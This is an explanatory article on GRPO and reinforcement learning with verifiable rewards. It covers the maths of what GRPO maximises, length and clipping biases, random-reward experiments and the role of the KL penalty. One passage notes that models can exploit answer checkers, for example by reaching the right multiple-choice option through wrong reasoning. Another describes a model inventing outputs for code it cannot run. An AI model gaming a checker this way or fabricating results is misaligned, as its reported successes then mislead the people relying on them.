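# GRPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what is maximised, and how far the model moves from its starting point

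## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, GRPO and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the right ones more probable. Nobody has to rate the answers or write solutions for the model to copy. Developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has become a standard algorithm for it.

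Earlier reinforcement learning methods for language models included a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. Many RLVR runs omit this penalty, and a common defence is that a model trained on its own samples stays close to its starting point anyway. Whether it does depends on what the training loss contains and how "close" is defined.

### From language model to policy

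Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a response by drawing a token, appending it to the text, drawing again, and stopping when it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) define the reward r(x, y) as 1 if response y to question x is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training objective as finding the weights that maximise the average reward. For a single question, that average is the success probability p, the chance that one sampled response is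 correct.

The checker is an ordinary program with no slope for an optimiser to follow, so the gradient has to come from the model's probabilities. The average reward for a question is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all responses. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives a sum of r · ∇π, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π, that sum is itself an average over the model's own samples:

∇(average reward) = average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

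The training program samples some responses, scores them, computes the direction in weight space that would raise each response's log-probability, and adds up those directions, each weighted by that response's reward. This is the policy gradient, and its simplest version is called REINFORCE.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw gradient estimate is very noisy. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, where the baseline is a number that does not depend on the response being scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, explains that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes a sampled response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely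 if it is negative.

The derivation requires samples from the current model, which is what "on-policy" means. Most training called on-policy meets this requirement only approximately. Lambert reports that trainers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of samples, so any step after the first uses samples from a slightly older version of the model. Large systems also sample on one set of machines and train on another, with a lag between them, and the two pieces of software compute slightly different probabilities even from identical weights.

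### The GRPO loss, term by term

GRPO comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model, trained to predict the reward from each token onwards. That network costs a great deal of memory, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. GRPO dispenses with it. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, and the group's own mean reward serves as the baseline:

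Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in response i carries the same advantage Aᵢ.

Take a group of eight in which one response is correct. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The correct response gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The advantages sum to zero, so the single correct response carries as much weight upwards as the seven wrong ones carry downwards between them. With four correct out of eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1. With seven correct, each correct response would get only +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65. (These figures divide by G inside the standard deviation; dividing by G − 1 turns 2.65 and −0.38 into 2.47 and −0.35.)

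If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools on mathematics problems, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages exactly zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead discards such groups. Either way, the model learns nothing about the question from that group. This happens often on hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing no correct response. For a group of 64, the size that Shao and colleagues used, the chance is 53%.

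The full objective, which the optimiser maximises (the loss is its negative), is the average over the G responses, and over the tokens t within each response, of

min[ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ] − β · KLᵢₜ

Here ρᵢₜ is the probability the current model gives to token t of response i, divided by the probability the model gave that token when sampling it. The ratio corrects for stale data when one batch is used for several gradient steps. At the first step, the ratio equals 1 and the expression reduces to the ordinary policy gradient with Aᵢ as the weight.

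Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once the ratio has left a band around 1. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when sampled. If the response is correct, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the gradient vanishes. For a wrong response, the objective rises as the probability falls and becomes flat below 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gradient vanishes only when the probability has left the band in the direction that raises the objective. If the probability of a token from a correct response has fallen below 0.08, the full gradient still pushes it up.

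This expression contains three policies, which are often confused in discussions of how far the model moves. The current policy π changes at every gradient step. The sampling policy is a frozen copy of the model that generated the current batch, and a newer copy replaces it at the next round of sampling. The reference policy π_ref stays fixed, is usually the starting model π₀, and enters only through the KL term, with weight β. Clipping compares the current policy with the sampling policy, which moves along with training, so it doesn't limit the total distance from π₀. With β = 0, the starting model doesn't appear in the loss and affects training only as the initialization.

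The original GRPO run differed quite a bit from the RLVR runs that later adopted the algorithm. Shao and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 and made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Their rewards came from a learned reward model rather than a checker. They also described an iterative version that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each outer round, so even the KL penalty may not measure distance from π₀. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which is typical of the later runs, uses a rule-based verifier for the reward and no KL term. What is maximised without that term has to be worked out separately, because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts.

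### KL divergence and its two directions

The penalty measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes y of P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, sometimes drastically. Suppose a question has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and the starting model π₀ gives each a probability of 0.5.

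| Trained model's probability of the right response | KL(π‖π₀), nats | KL(π₀‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |

KL(π‖π₀) averages over the trained model's responses and is large when the trained model often produces responses that are very unlikely under the starting model. KL(π₀‖π) averages over the starting model's responses and is large when some of them have become very unlikely under the trained model. For example, if the starting model is right half the time, and training eliminates its wrong answers but keeps the relative probabilities of its right ones, KL(π‖π₀) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats and KL(π₀‖π) is infinite.

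GRPO's penalty is meant to estimate KL(π‖π_ref). Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Shao and colleagues estimate it from the sampled tokens. The penalty for each token is u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability of that token divided by the current model's. Over the current model's samples, −ln u averages to the divergence and u − 1 averages to zero, so including u − 1 adds no bias, and it keeps every estimate from going negative. These averages hold only approximately if the samples come from a slightly older version of the model.

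Papers disagree on which direction of the KL divergence to call "forward". In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and reserves "forward" for the case where the fixed target distribution comes first, as in supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given responses). Even the same notation can have both names. In the textbook, KL(P‖Q) is the reverse KL in the passage on the penalty, where P is the trained model, and the forward KL a few pages later, where P is the target. It is therefore safest to state which distribution comes first.

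A KL figure should also specify whether it is per token or per response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so per-token divergences add up over the length of the response. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.2 nats over a 200-token answer and 10 nats over a 10,000-token answer. Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on hard problems. At 10 nats, the trained model's typical response is about 22,000 times more probable under the trained model than under the starting one. Both kinds of figure appear in training logs and papers, and they can't be compared without the response length.

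KL divergence compares two distributions over responses to a given prompt, so any single figure is an average that depends on which prompts are used. A model trained on competition mathematics might have moved by many nats on competition problems and hardly at all on requests for a recipe. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, is a main source of the claim that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point. It measures KL(π₀‖π) on prompts from the newly trained task, whereas GRPO's penalty uses the opposite direction.

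### Why the penalty was there

The penalty came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. The scores are a proxy for those preferences, and the reward model is fitted to a limited set of responses. If the policy is optimised hard against the scores, it can drift towards bad responses that score well. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical working that ends in wildly wrong answers. He also reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the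 other. A penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) keeps the policy to the kinds of responses for which the reward model's scores still reflect people's preferences.

A program that compares a final answer with the known one is not a fitted proxy in this sense. According to *Recent reasoning research*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, many developers concluded that the KL penalty is unnecessary because there is no reward model to over-optimise. The post accepts this for base models, which come straight from pretraining and have to change a good deal to become reasoning models, but allows that the penalty could still help when training starts from a model already tuned to follow instructions. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* justify omitting the penalty differently, arguing that it hinders exploration.

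The over-optimisation argument is sound, but it covers less than people sometimes assume. Models can exploit checkers too. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from their training set because a model can reach the right option by wrong reasoning. The penalty was also meant to protect abilities that the reward does not measure. Even a flawless algebra checker doesn't test whether the model can still translate Portuguese. Developers who drop the penalty and still expect such abilities to survive are relying on something else to keep the model near its starting point, and the usual candidate is on-policy sampling.

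### Three claims about staying close

The claim that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point can mean at least three things. It can mean that each gradient step changes the probabilities of responses only slightly. It can mean that, of all the policies that solve the task, training ends at the one with the least KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Or it can mean that trained models have been measured and found to differ little from π₀ in their weights or outputs.

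Making small updates, staying close to the starting model π₀, and ending at the successful policy closest to π₀ are separate properties, and none implies the others. A thousand small updates in a consistent direction add up to a large move. If the starting model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, any policy that always succeeds is at least ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats from it in KL(π‖π₀), so even the closest successful policy can be far away. A model can also be close to π₀ without being the closest successful policy, or without having solved the task at all.

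Writers easily switch between them. Lambert's account of *RL's Razor* begins with the paper's claim that the finished model is closer to π₀ than other models that do equally well on the new task. He then offers an intuition about a single step, which is that on-policy methods sample responses to which the model already gives some probability, so each update stays near the current distribution. But the current distribution moves with every update, and the intuition gives no reason for it to stay near π₀.

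## What GRPO maximises when the KL penalty is left out

At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, with β = 0, GRPO's objective is the average of the group's advantages, which is zero for both a hopeless model and a nearly perfect one. The logged loss therefore does not show what GRPO is maximising, and *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is no guide to progress. The average direction of the updates is more informative, because it is the gradient of a function that can be worked out for 0/1 rewards.

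### The arcsine objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, did the calculation. Take one question with success probability p, and suppose the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation match their true values. A reward that equals 1 with probability p has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

average over y drawn from π of [(r − p) / √(p(1 − p))] · ∇log π(y | x)

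The subtracted p is a baseline, so it drops out of the average, and the average of r · ∇log π is ∇p. What remains is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, the gradient of any function h(p) is h′(p) · ∇p. GRPO therefore maximises the function whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is h(p) = 2 · arcsin(√p). The arcsine contributes 1/√(1 − p) to the derivative, the square root contributes 1/(2√p), and the 2s cancel. The function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1, steeply at both ends and more gently in the middle.

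The same method gives the objectives of other algorithms. Plain REINFORCE multiplies ∇log π by the raw reward, so its average update is ∇p and it maximises p. Some other methods sample responses until a set number are correct, then train the model to imitate only those. The average of ∇log π over correct responses is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, so these methods maximise log p. If GRPO divided by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation, it would maximise the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

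The methods differ in the weight h′(p) that multiplies each question's ∇p:

| Success probability p | REINFORCE (p) | GRPO (2·arcsin √p) | Correct samples only (log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.01 |

Summed over questions, p is the expected number of correct answers if the model attempts each question once, and log p is the logarithm of the probability that it answers them all correctly. Maximising log p resembles maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning, but Davis and Recht accept that description only where a question has a single correct response. They know of no justification for the arcsine objective.

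In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to GRPO's weights in the table as a "difficulty bias", because questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right count for more than the rest. The weight on ∇p is larger for those questions, but ∇p itself shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a single adjustable number sets a question's log-odds. As that number moves, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient with respect to the number is p(1 − p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under log p. GRPO's gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Questions of middling difficulty therefore still move the model most under GRPO, though by a smaller margin than under REINFORCE.

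The choice of h does not change the optimum on a single question, because every h here increases with p. It also does not change the optimum on many questions if the model can reach p = 1 on all of them together. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard losses for a classifier, and see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

The choice of objective matters when one question improves at another's expense, or when training stops short of the optimum, as real training does. Suppose an update would raise the probability p of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 on one question and lower it from 0.50 to 0.40 on another. The expected number of correct answers, which REINFORCE maximises, falls by 0.01. The sum of log p also falls, by 0.13, but the GRPO objective rises by 0.24. If the first question goes from 0.01 to 0.10 instead, the GRPO objective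 rises by the same amount, and the sum of log p rises too. GRPO will therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on middling questions if that makes easy ones nearly certain or produces some correct answers on hard ones.

### What a finite group changes

Real groups have 8 or 16 or 64 responses, and the population formula overstates how unevenly GRPO then treats questions. Davis and Recht give the exact correction. Pick one response and let s be the number of correct ones among the other G − 1. Its advantage depends only on s and on whether it is itself correct: call it bₛ if it is and aₛ if it isn't. The average weight on ∇p is then

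w(p) = sum over s from 0 to G − 1 of (bₛ − aₛ) · C(G − 1, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s)

where C(G − 1, s) counts the ways of choosing which s of the others are correct. An expression of this form is a Bernstein polynomial. It blends G fixed numbers, using the binomial probabilities of s as the proportions. For GRPO with G = 8 the numbers are 2.65, 2.11, 1.87, 1.77, 1.77, 1.87, 2.11 and 2.65. The first one is easy to check: if the other seven responses are wrong, a correct response gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets 0, because then the whole group is wrong.

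A blend can't exceed its largest ingredient, so the weight never rises above √(G − 1), whereas the population formula goes to infinity at both ends. Working the polynomial out for two group sizes gives:

| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 64 | Unlimited group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With eight responses, a question at p = 0.01 has only 1.4 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, compared with five times in the population formula. GRPO with small groups is therefore much closer to plain REINFORCE than the arcsine formula would imply. With two or three responses, every question has the same weight, so GRPO maximises p exactly. The trade in the example above still produces a gain at G = 8, but the gain shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.035. Some programs also add a small constant to the standard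 deviation, and Davis and Recht find that the objective looks more like p as this constant grows.

These weights are averages over very uneven updates. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, the 92% of groups without a correct response produce no update. The weight of 2.61 comes entirely from the other 8%, where the update is about thirteen times as strong as the average. Discarding the groups that produce no update leaves the questions' relative weights unchanged. Resampling each question until a group contains both correct and incorrect responses changes them, and would raise the weight at p = 0.01 from 2.61 to about 34, well above the weight under the arcsine objective.

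Training on correct samples has a similar limit. If the program draws eight responses, imitates whichever are correct and skips the question when none are, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p. At p = 0.01 this is 7.7, whereas maximising log p requires a weight of 1/p, or 100. To maximise log p exactly, the program has to keep sampling until it has enough correct responses, which at p = 0.01 takes a hundred attempts per correct response on average.

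Davis and Recht also show how to choose advantages that give a particular h. If bₛ − aₛ equals h′ at s/(G − 1), the resulting objective approaches h as the group grows. GRPO's designers could thus have chosen a different normalisation to target a different h.

### Division by length, and Dr. GRPO

So far the update has followed the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. The published GRPO objective instead averages over the tokens, dividing each response's contribution by its length |y|, so the update is no longer the gradient of any function of p.

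In a large group, and ignoring the standard deviation, each response is now treated as if its reward were (r − p)/|y|. If p = 0.5, a correct response scores +0.0025 at 200 tokens and +0.0005 at 1,000 tokens, while a wrong one scores −0.0025 and −0.0005 at those lengths. Short correct responses are therefore rewarded most, and long wrong responses are penalised least. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed that it partly explains why responses grow longer during training, which others had taken as a sign of developing reasoning ability. They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although it isn't in the PPO formula. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

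Their remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and a constant, such as the maximum response length, replaces the actual length. In the previous section's notation, bₛ − aₛ is then 1 − 1/G for every s. The average update is therefore a constant times ∇p, so Dr. GRPO maximises p, as plain REINFORCE does. Liu and colleagues assume β = 0 throughout.

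They compared the two losses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics. At first, response length rose with reward under both. After the reward levelled off, length kept rising under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining behaved the same way. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison can't strictly separate the effect of dividing by length from that of dividing by the standard deviation, though only dividing by length should make wrong answers in particular longer.

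Two other papers support that reading. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces much of the lengthening to training on incorrect responses. A form of repeated supervised fine-tuning produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect samples than when it used only correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that weighting by 1/|y| made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to a single prompt vary widely in length, but not on a distilled reasoning model whose lengths vary less.

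Dr. GRPO is one of several repairs. Fontana and colleagues put ten group-based methods into one formula and list the weight that each gives to a token. Five of them show the range:

| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Divides each token's term by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original | yes | length of its own response |
| GRPO, as in DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | length of its own response |
| DAPO | yes | total length of the group |
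| GCPO | yes | a constant |
| Dr. GRPO | no | a constant |

If we ignore clipping, GRPO's weights correspond to maximising the arcsine objective, and Dr. GRPO's to maximising p, the probability of a correct answer. DAPO gives all tokens in a group equal weight, which removes the preference for long wrong answers over short ones but makes a question that draws long responses count for less than one that draws short responses. The name "GRPO" in a paper's title is therefore not enough to tell which objective the run maximised.

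Unequal weights also affect tokens that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. If every response in a group opens with the same few words, the contributions to those words cancel under equal weights, because the advantages sum to zero, but they don't cancel when each is divided by the response's length. In a group of two, with a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400, each shared opening token receives 1/100 − 1/400 = +0.0075. If the lengths are swapped, it receives −0.0075. The model therefore becomes more or less likely to open that way depending on which response is shorter. This is a bias when it arises as a by-product of the loss, though Fontana and colleagues suggest that a designer could use it deliberately to control verbosity.

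The optimiser also distorts what is maximised. Most GRPO runs use AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Fontana and colleagues prove that, with AdamW and β = 0, multiplying all rewards by a constant has no effect on training. Constant factors such as Dr. GRPO's 1 − 1/G therefore have no effect, and only the relative weights of questions and responses matter. The proof assumes that the small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible, which may not hold in programs that set it to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. The result also doesn't hold with a KL penalty in the loss, because scaling the rewards then changes their size relative to the penalty.

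### Clipping and reused samples

The results above all describe the first gradient step after sampling. On later steps with the same batch, the samples come from an older version of the model, and the ratio ρ only partly corrects for this. A full correction would weight each response by the product of its tokens' ratios, whereas GRPO weights each token by its own ratio alone. The full product is unbiased but can be very noisy, so GRPO and PPO use per-token ratios, which introduce some bias but are more stable.

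Clipping adds a second bias, because it removes some contributions from the average and keeps others. With ε = 0.2, a token from a correct response that had probability 0.01 at sampling gets no gradient once its probability rises above 0.012. For a token that started at 0.80, the limit is 0.96, and a token that started above about 0.83 never reaches its limit, which would be greater than 1. The clipped objective therefore leaves common tokens more room to rise, in absolute terms, than rare ones. Fontana and colleagues show that AdamW's momentum keeps moving the weights for a while after clipping has set the gradient to zero, so these limits are not strict.

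Another derivation reaches the GRPO update without assuming that the samples are fresh. Imagine that at each step the trainer wants the policy that maximises average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the current model πₜ, where τ sets how cautious the step is. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales. At that solution the quantity r(y) − τ · ln(π(y)/πₜ(y)) is the same for every response. So one can take any group of responses, from any source, and penalise the squared differences in this quantity between every pair. At π = πₜ, the downhill direction of that penalty is

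sum over the group of (rᵢ − mean reward) · ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

up to a constant, which is the GRPO update without the standard deviation. Nothing in the argument requires that πₜ wrote the responses.

Under this off-policy interpretation, group-relative REINFORCE on stale samples is still a sensible step towards a better policy, although it no longer follows the gradient of p. Clipping then seems to act more as a limit on how far the policy moves than as part of a statistical correction. The KL term in the derivation measures distance from the current model, so it does not keep the policy close to π₀.

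### Random rewards

GRPO can improve a model's score even when the reward carries no information, which the objective alone doesn't explain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards ranging from accurate to random. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Zhihong Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding a particular wrong answer to each question added 24.1, rewarding any response that put something in an answer box added 13.8, and rewarding responses by coin toss added 21.4.

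When a coin toss decides the reward, every response has the same chance of being rewarded, whatever it contains. The success probability GRPO uses is therefore constant, so any function h of it is also constant and the average unclipped update is zero. The fact that most rewarded responses were correct doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO penalises the unrewarded responses and most of those were correct too. The gain must come from the parts of the algorithm that the clean objective omits, from chance, or from the measurement.

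Shao, Li and colleagues proposed that clipping explains why random rewards can improve a model. If clipping lets the probabilities of common tokens rise further than those of rare ones, the random upward and downward updates no longer cancel, and the model drifts towards whatever it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code in the middle of a solution and then makes up the output, because it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 35.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, it did this in more than 90% of responses. Llama and OLMo models, which have no similarly helpful habit, gained little from random rewards or got worse. When the researchers turned clipping off, or took only one gradient step per batch so that it never applied, random rewards no longer gave a reliable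 gain, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This is weaker evidence than the runs that improved without clipping, because the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction could push steadily in one direction. The accumulated effect of a steady push would exceed that of noise 17 times its size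 after about 17² ≈ 290 independent draws. Clipping did reliably make the model's outputs less varied.

Chen and colleagues instead base their explanation on the model's strength. Random rewards misdirect credit that should have gone to correct responses, and they argue that a strong model loses less this way. Their formula for the expected loss of credit in a group of G responses with c correct is c(G − c)/G. This is small when nearly all responses are correct, but equally small when nearly all are wrong, so the total can't explain why weak models fail to benefit. To explain that, they rely on a further result about which kind of error dominates. Even then, their account explains which models lose least from random rewards, but not how any model would improve.

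Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the strength account by holding the responses fixed. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers began adding more carefully chosen data. Both checkpoints trained on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. On responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On responses written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The quality of the responses can't explain the difference within each pair, so it must come from some property of the checkpoint being trained.

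The individual runs varied widely. The later checkpoint started at 13.5%, and its best run ended at 80%, far above the average. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random changes in accuracy would produce an average gain. Another experiment, which trained a checkpoint on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens, limits how much chance alone can explain. With a standard mathematics instruction around the random tokens, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

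A more deflationary explanation is that the starting score understated what the model could already do. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that Qwen-Math had probably seen MATH-500 during pretraining. Consistent with that, spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model. Contamination can't be the full explanation, since the problems that Mao and colleagues used were synthetic. Prompting may matter more. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original study, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Liu and colleagues had measured 50.6% for the same model with its usual template and 69.0% with no template. The coin-toss run ended at about 71%, so most of its gain on this benchmark could have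 come from recovering a score that the model could already reach with a different prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same criticism of claims of improved reasoning more generally. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

No single account explains all of these results, and two laboratories got different answers from nearly the same clipping test. The experiments don't contradict the arcsine result, which predicts an average update of zero for unclipped training on fresh samples, because none of them measured that average. They do show that a model can change even when its objective is flat. They also weaken the common inference that a model whose accuracy rises under a real checker has learned from the checker's verdicts, since rewards assigned by coin toss can add 21 points to accuracy.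 Shao, Li and colleagues therefore recommend random-reward runs as a control.

### What the objective leaves out

With β = 0, the idealised objective of GRPO averages a function of the success probability p over questions and has no term for the starting policy π₀. Two policies with the same success probability on every question therefore have the same value, even if one is almost identical to π₀ and the other is very different from it.

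The objective also does not depend on how probability is divided among correct responses, because p is their total probability. Suppose a question has two correct responses, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A trained model could keep that split, always give the first response, give each half the time, or always give the second. All four have p = 1 and the maximum value of every h in this section. Their values of KL(π‖π₀) are, in order, 0, 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30 nats.

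Which of these policies training produces depends on the path it takes from its starting point. Among correct responses, dividing by length favours shorter ones and clipping may favour ones that are already common, but neither compares the model with π₀.

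## What the KL penalty changes when it is kept

Without a KL penalty, all policies that always answer correctly have the same value, however they divide their probability among the correct responses, and adding the penalty breaks this tie. The objective with a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) has an exact solution, but most GRPO implementations apply a different penalty, which has a different optimum.

### The optimum under a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref)

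For a single question, the objective to maximise is

average over y drawn from π of r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Consider a "tilted" version of the reference model,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

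β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so the tilted model is the unique optimum. The same formula appeared in the derivation of GRPO for stale samples, but there the current model replaced π_ref, so the reference changed at every step.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) relative to the wrong ones, so the odds of success, p/(1 − p), also grow by e^(1/β). At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, that factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Here p_ref is the reference model's success probability:

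| β | Factor on the odds | Optimal p if p_ref = 0.2 | Optimal p if p_ref = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | above 0.9999999 | above 0.9999999 |

At β = 0.04, the optimal policy's success rate is below 50% only on questions that the reference model gets right less than about once in 72 billion attempts. A penalty this small hardly limits success, and its main effect is to select one successful policy out of many. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, so correct responses keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model splits its correct answers 0.9 to 0.1 between two responses, so does the optimal policy. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong responses removed and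 the remaining probabilities rescaled. Training at β = 0 may or may not find that policy.

The preference for this policy is also weak. In the same example, always giving the less likely correct response adds 2.30 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.04, the resulting penalty is 0.09 of the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001 it is 0.002, which may be too small to have a visible effect in a finite run.

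### The least divergence that a change requires

The KL divergence splits exactly into a part that depends on the success probability and a part that doesn't:

KL(π‖π_ref) = p · ln(p/p_ref) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref)) + p · D_correct + (1 − p) · D_wrong

D_correct is the divergence between the two models' distributions over correct responses alone, and D_wrong is the same for wrong responses. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are the least divergence at which a model can reach success probability p. For p = 1, they reduce to −ln p_ref, so raising the success probability from 0.2 to 1 requires a divergence of at least 1.61 nats. Raising it to 0.9 requires at least 1.15 nats. The tilted optimum attains this minimum because it leaves both conditional distributions unchanged.

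This helps interpret the KL measured on a trained model. If a model's success rate on a question rose from 0.2 to 1 and its measured KL(π‖π_ref) is 10 nats, the higher success rate accounts for only 1.6 nats, and the other 8.4 or so reflect a change in which correct responses the model gives.

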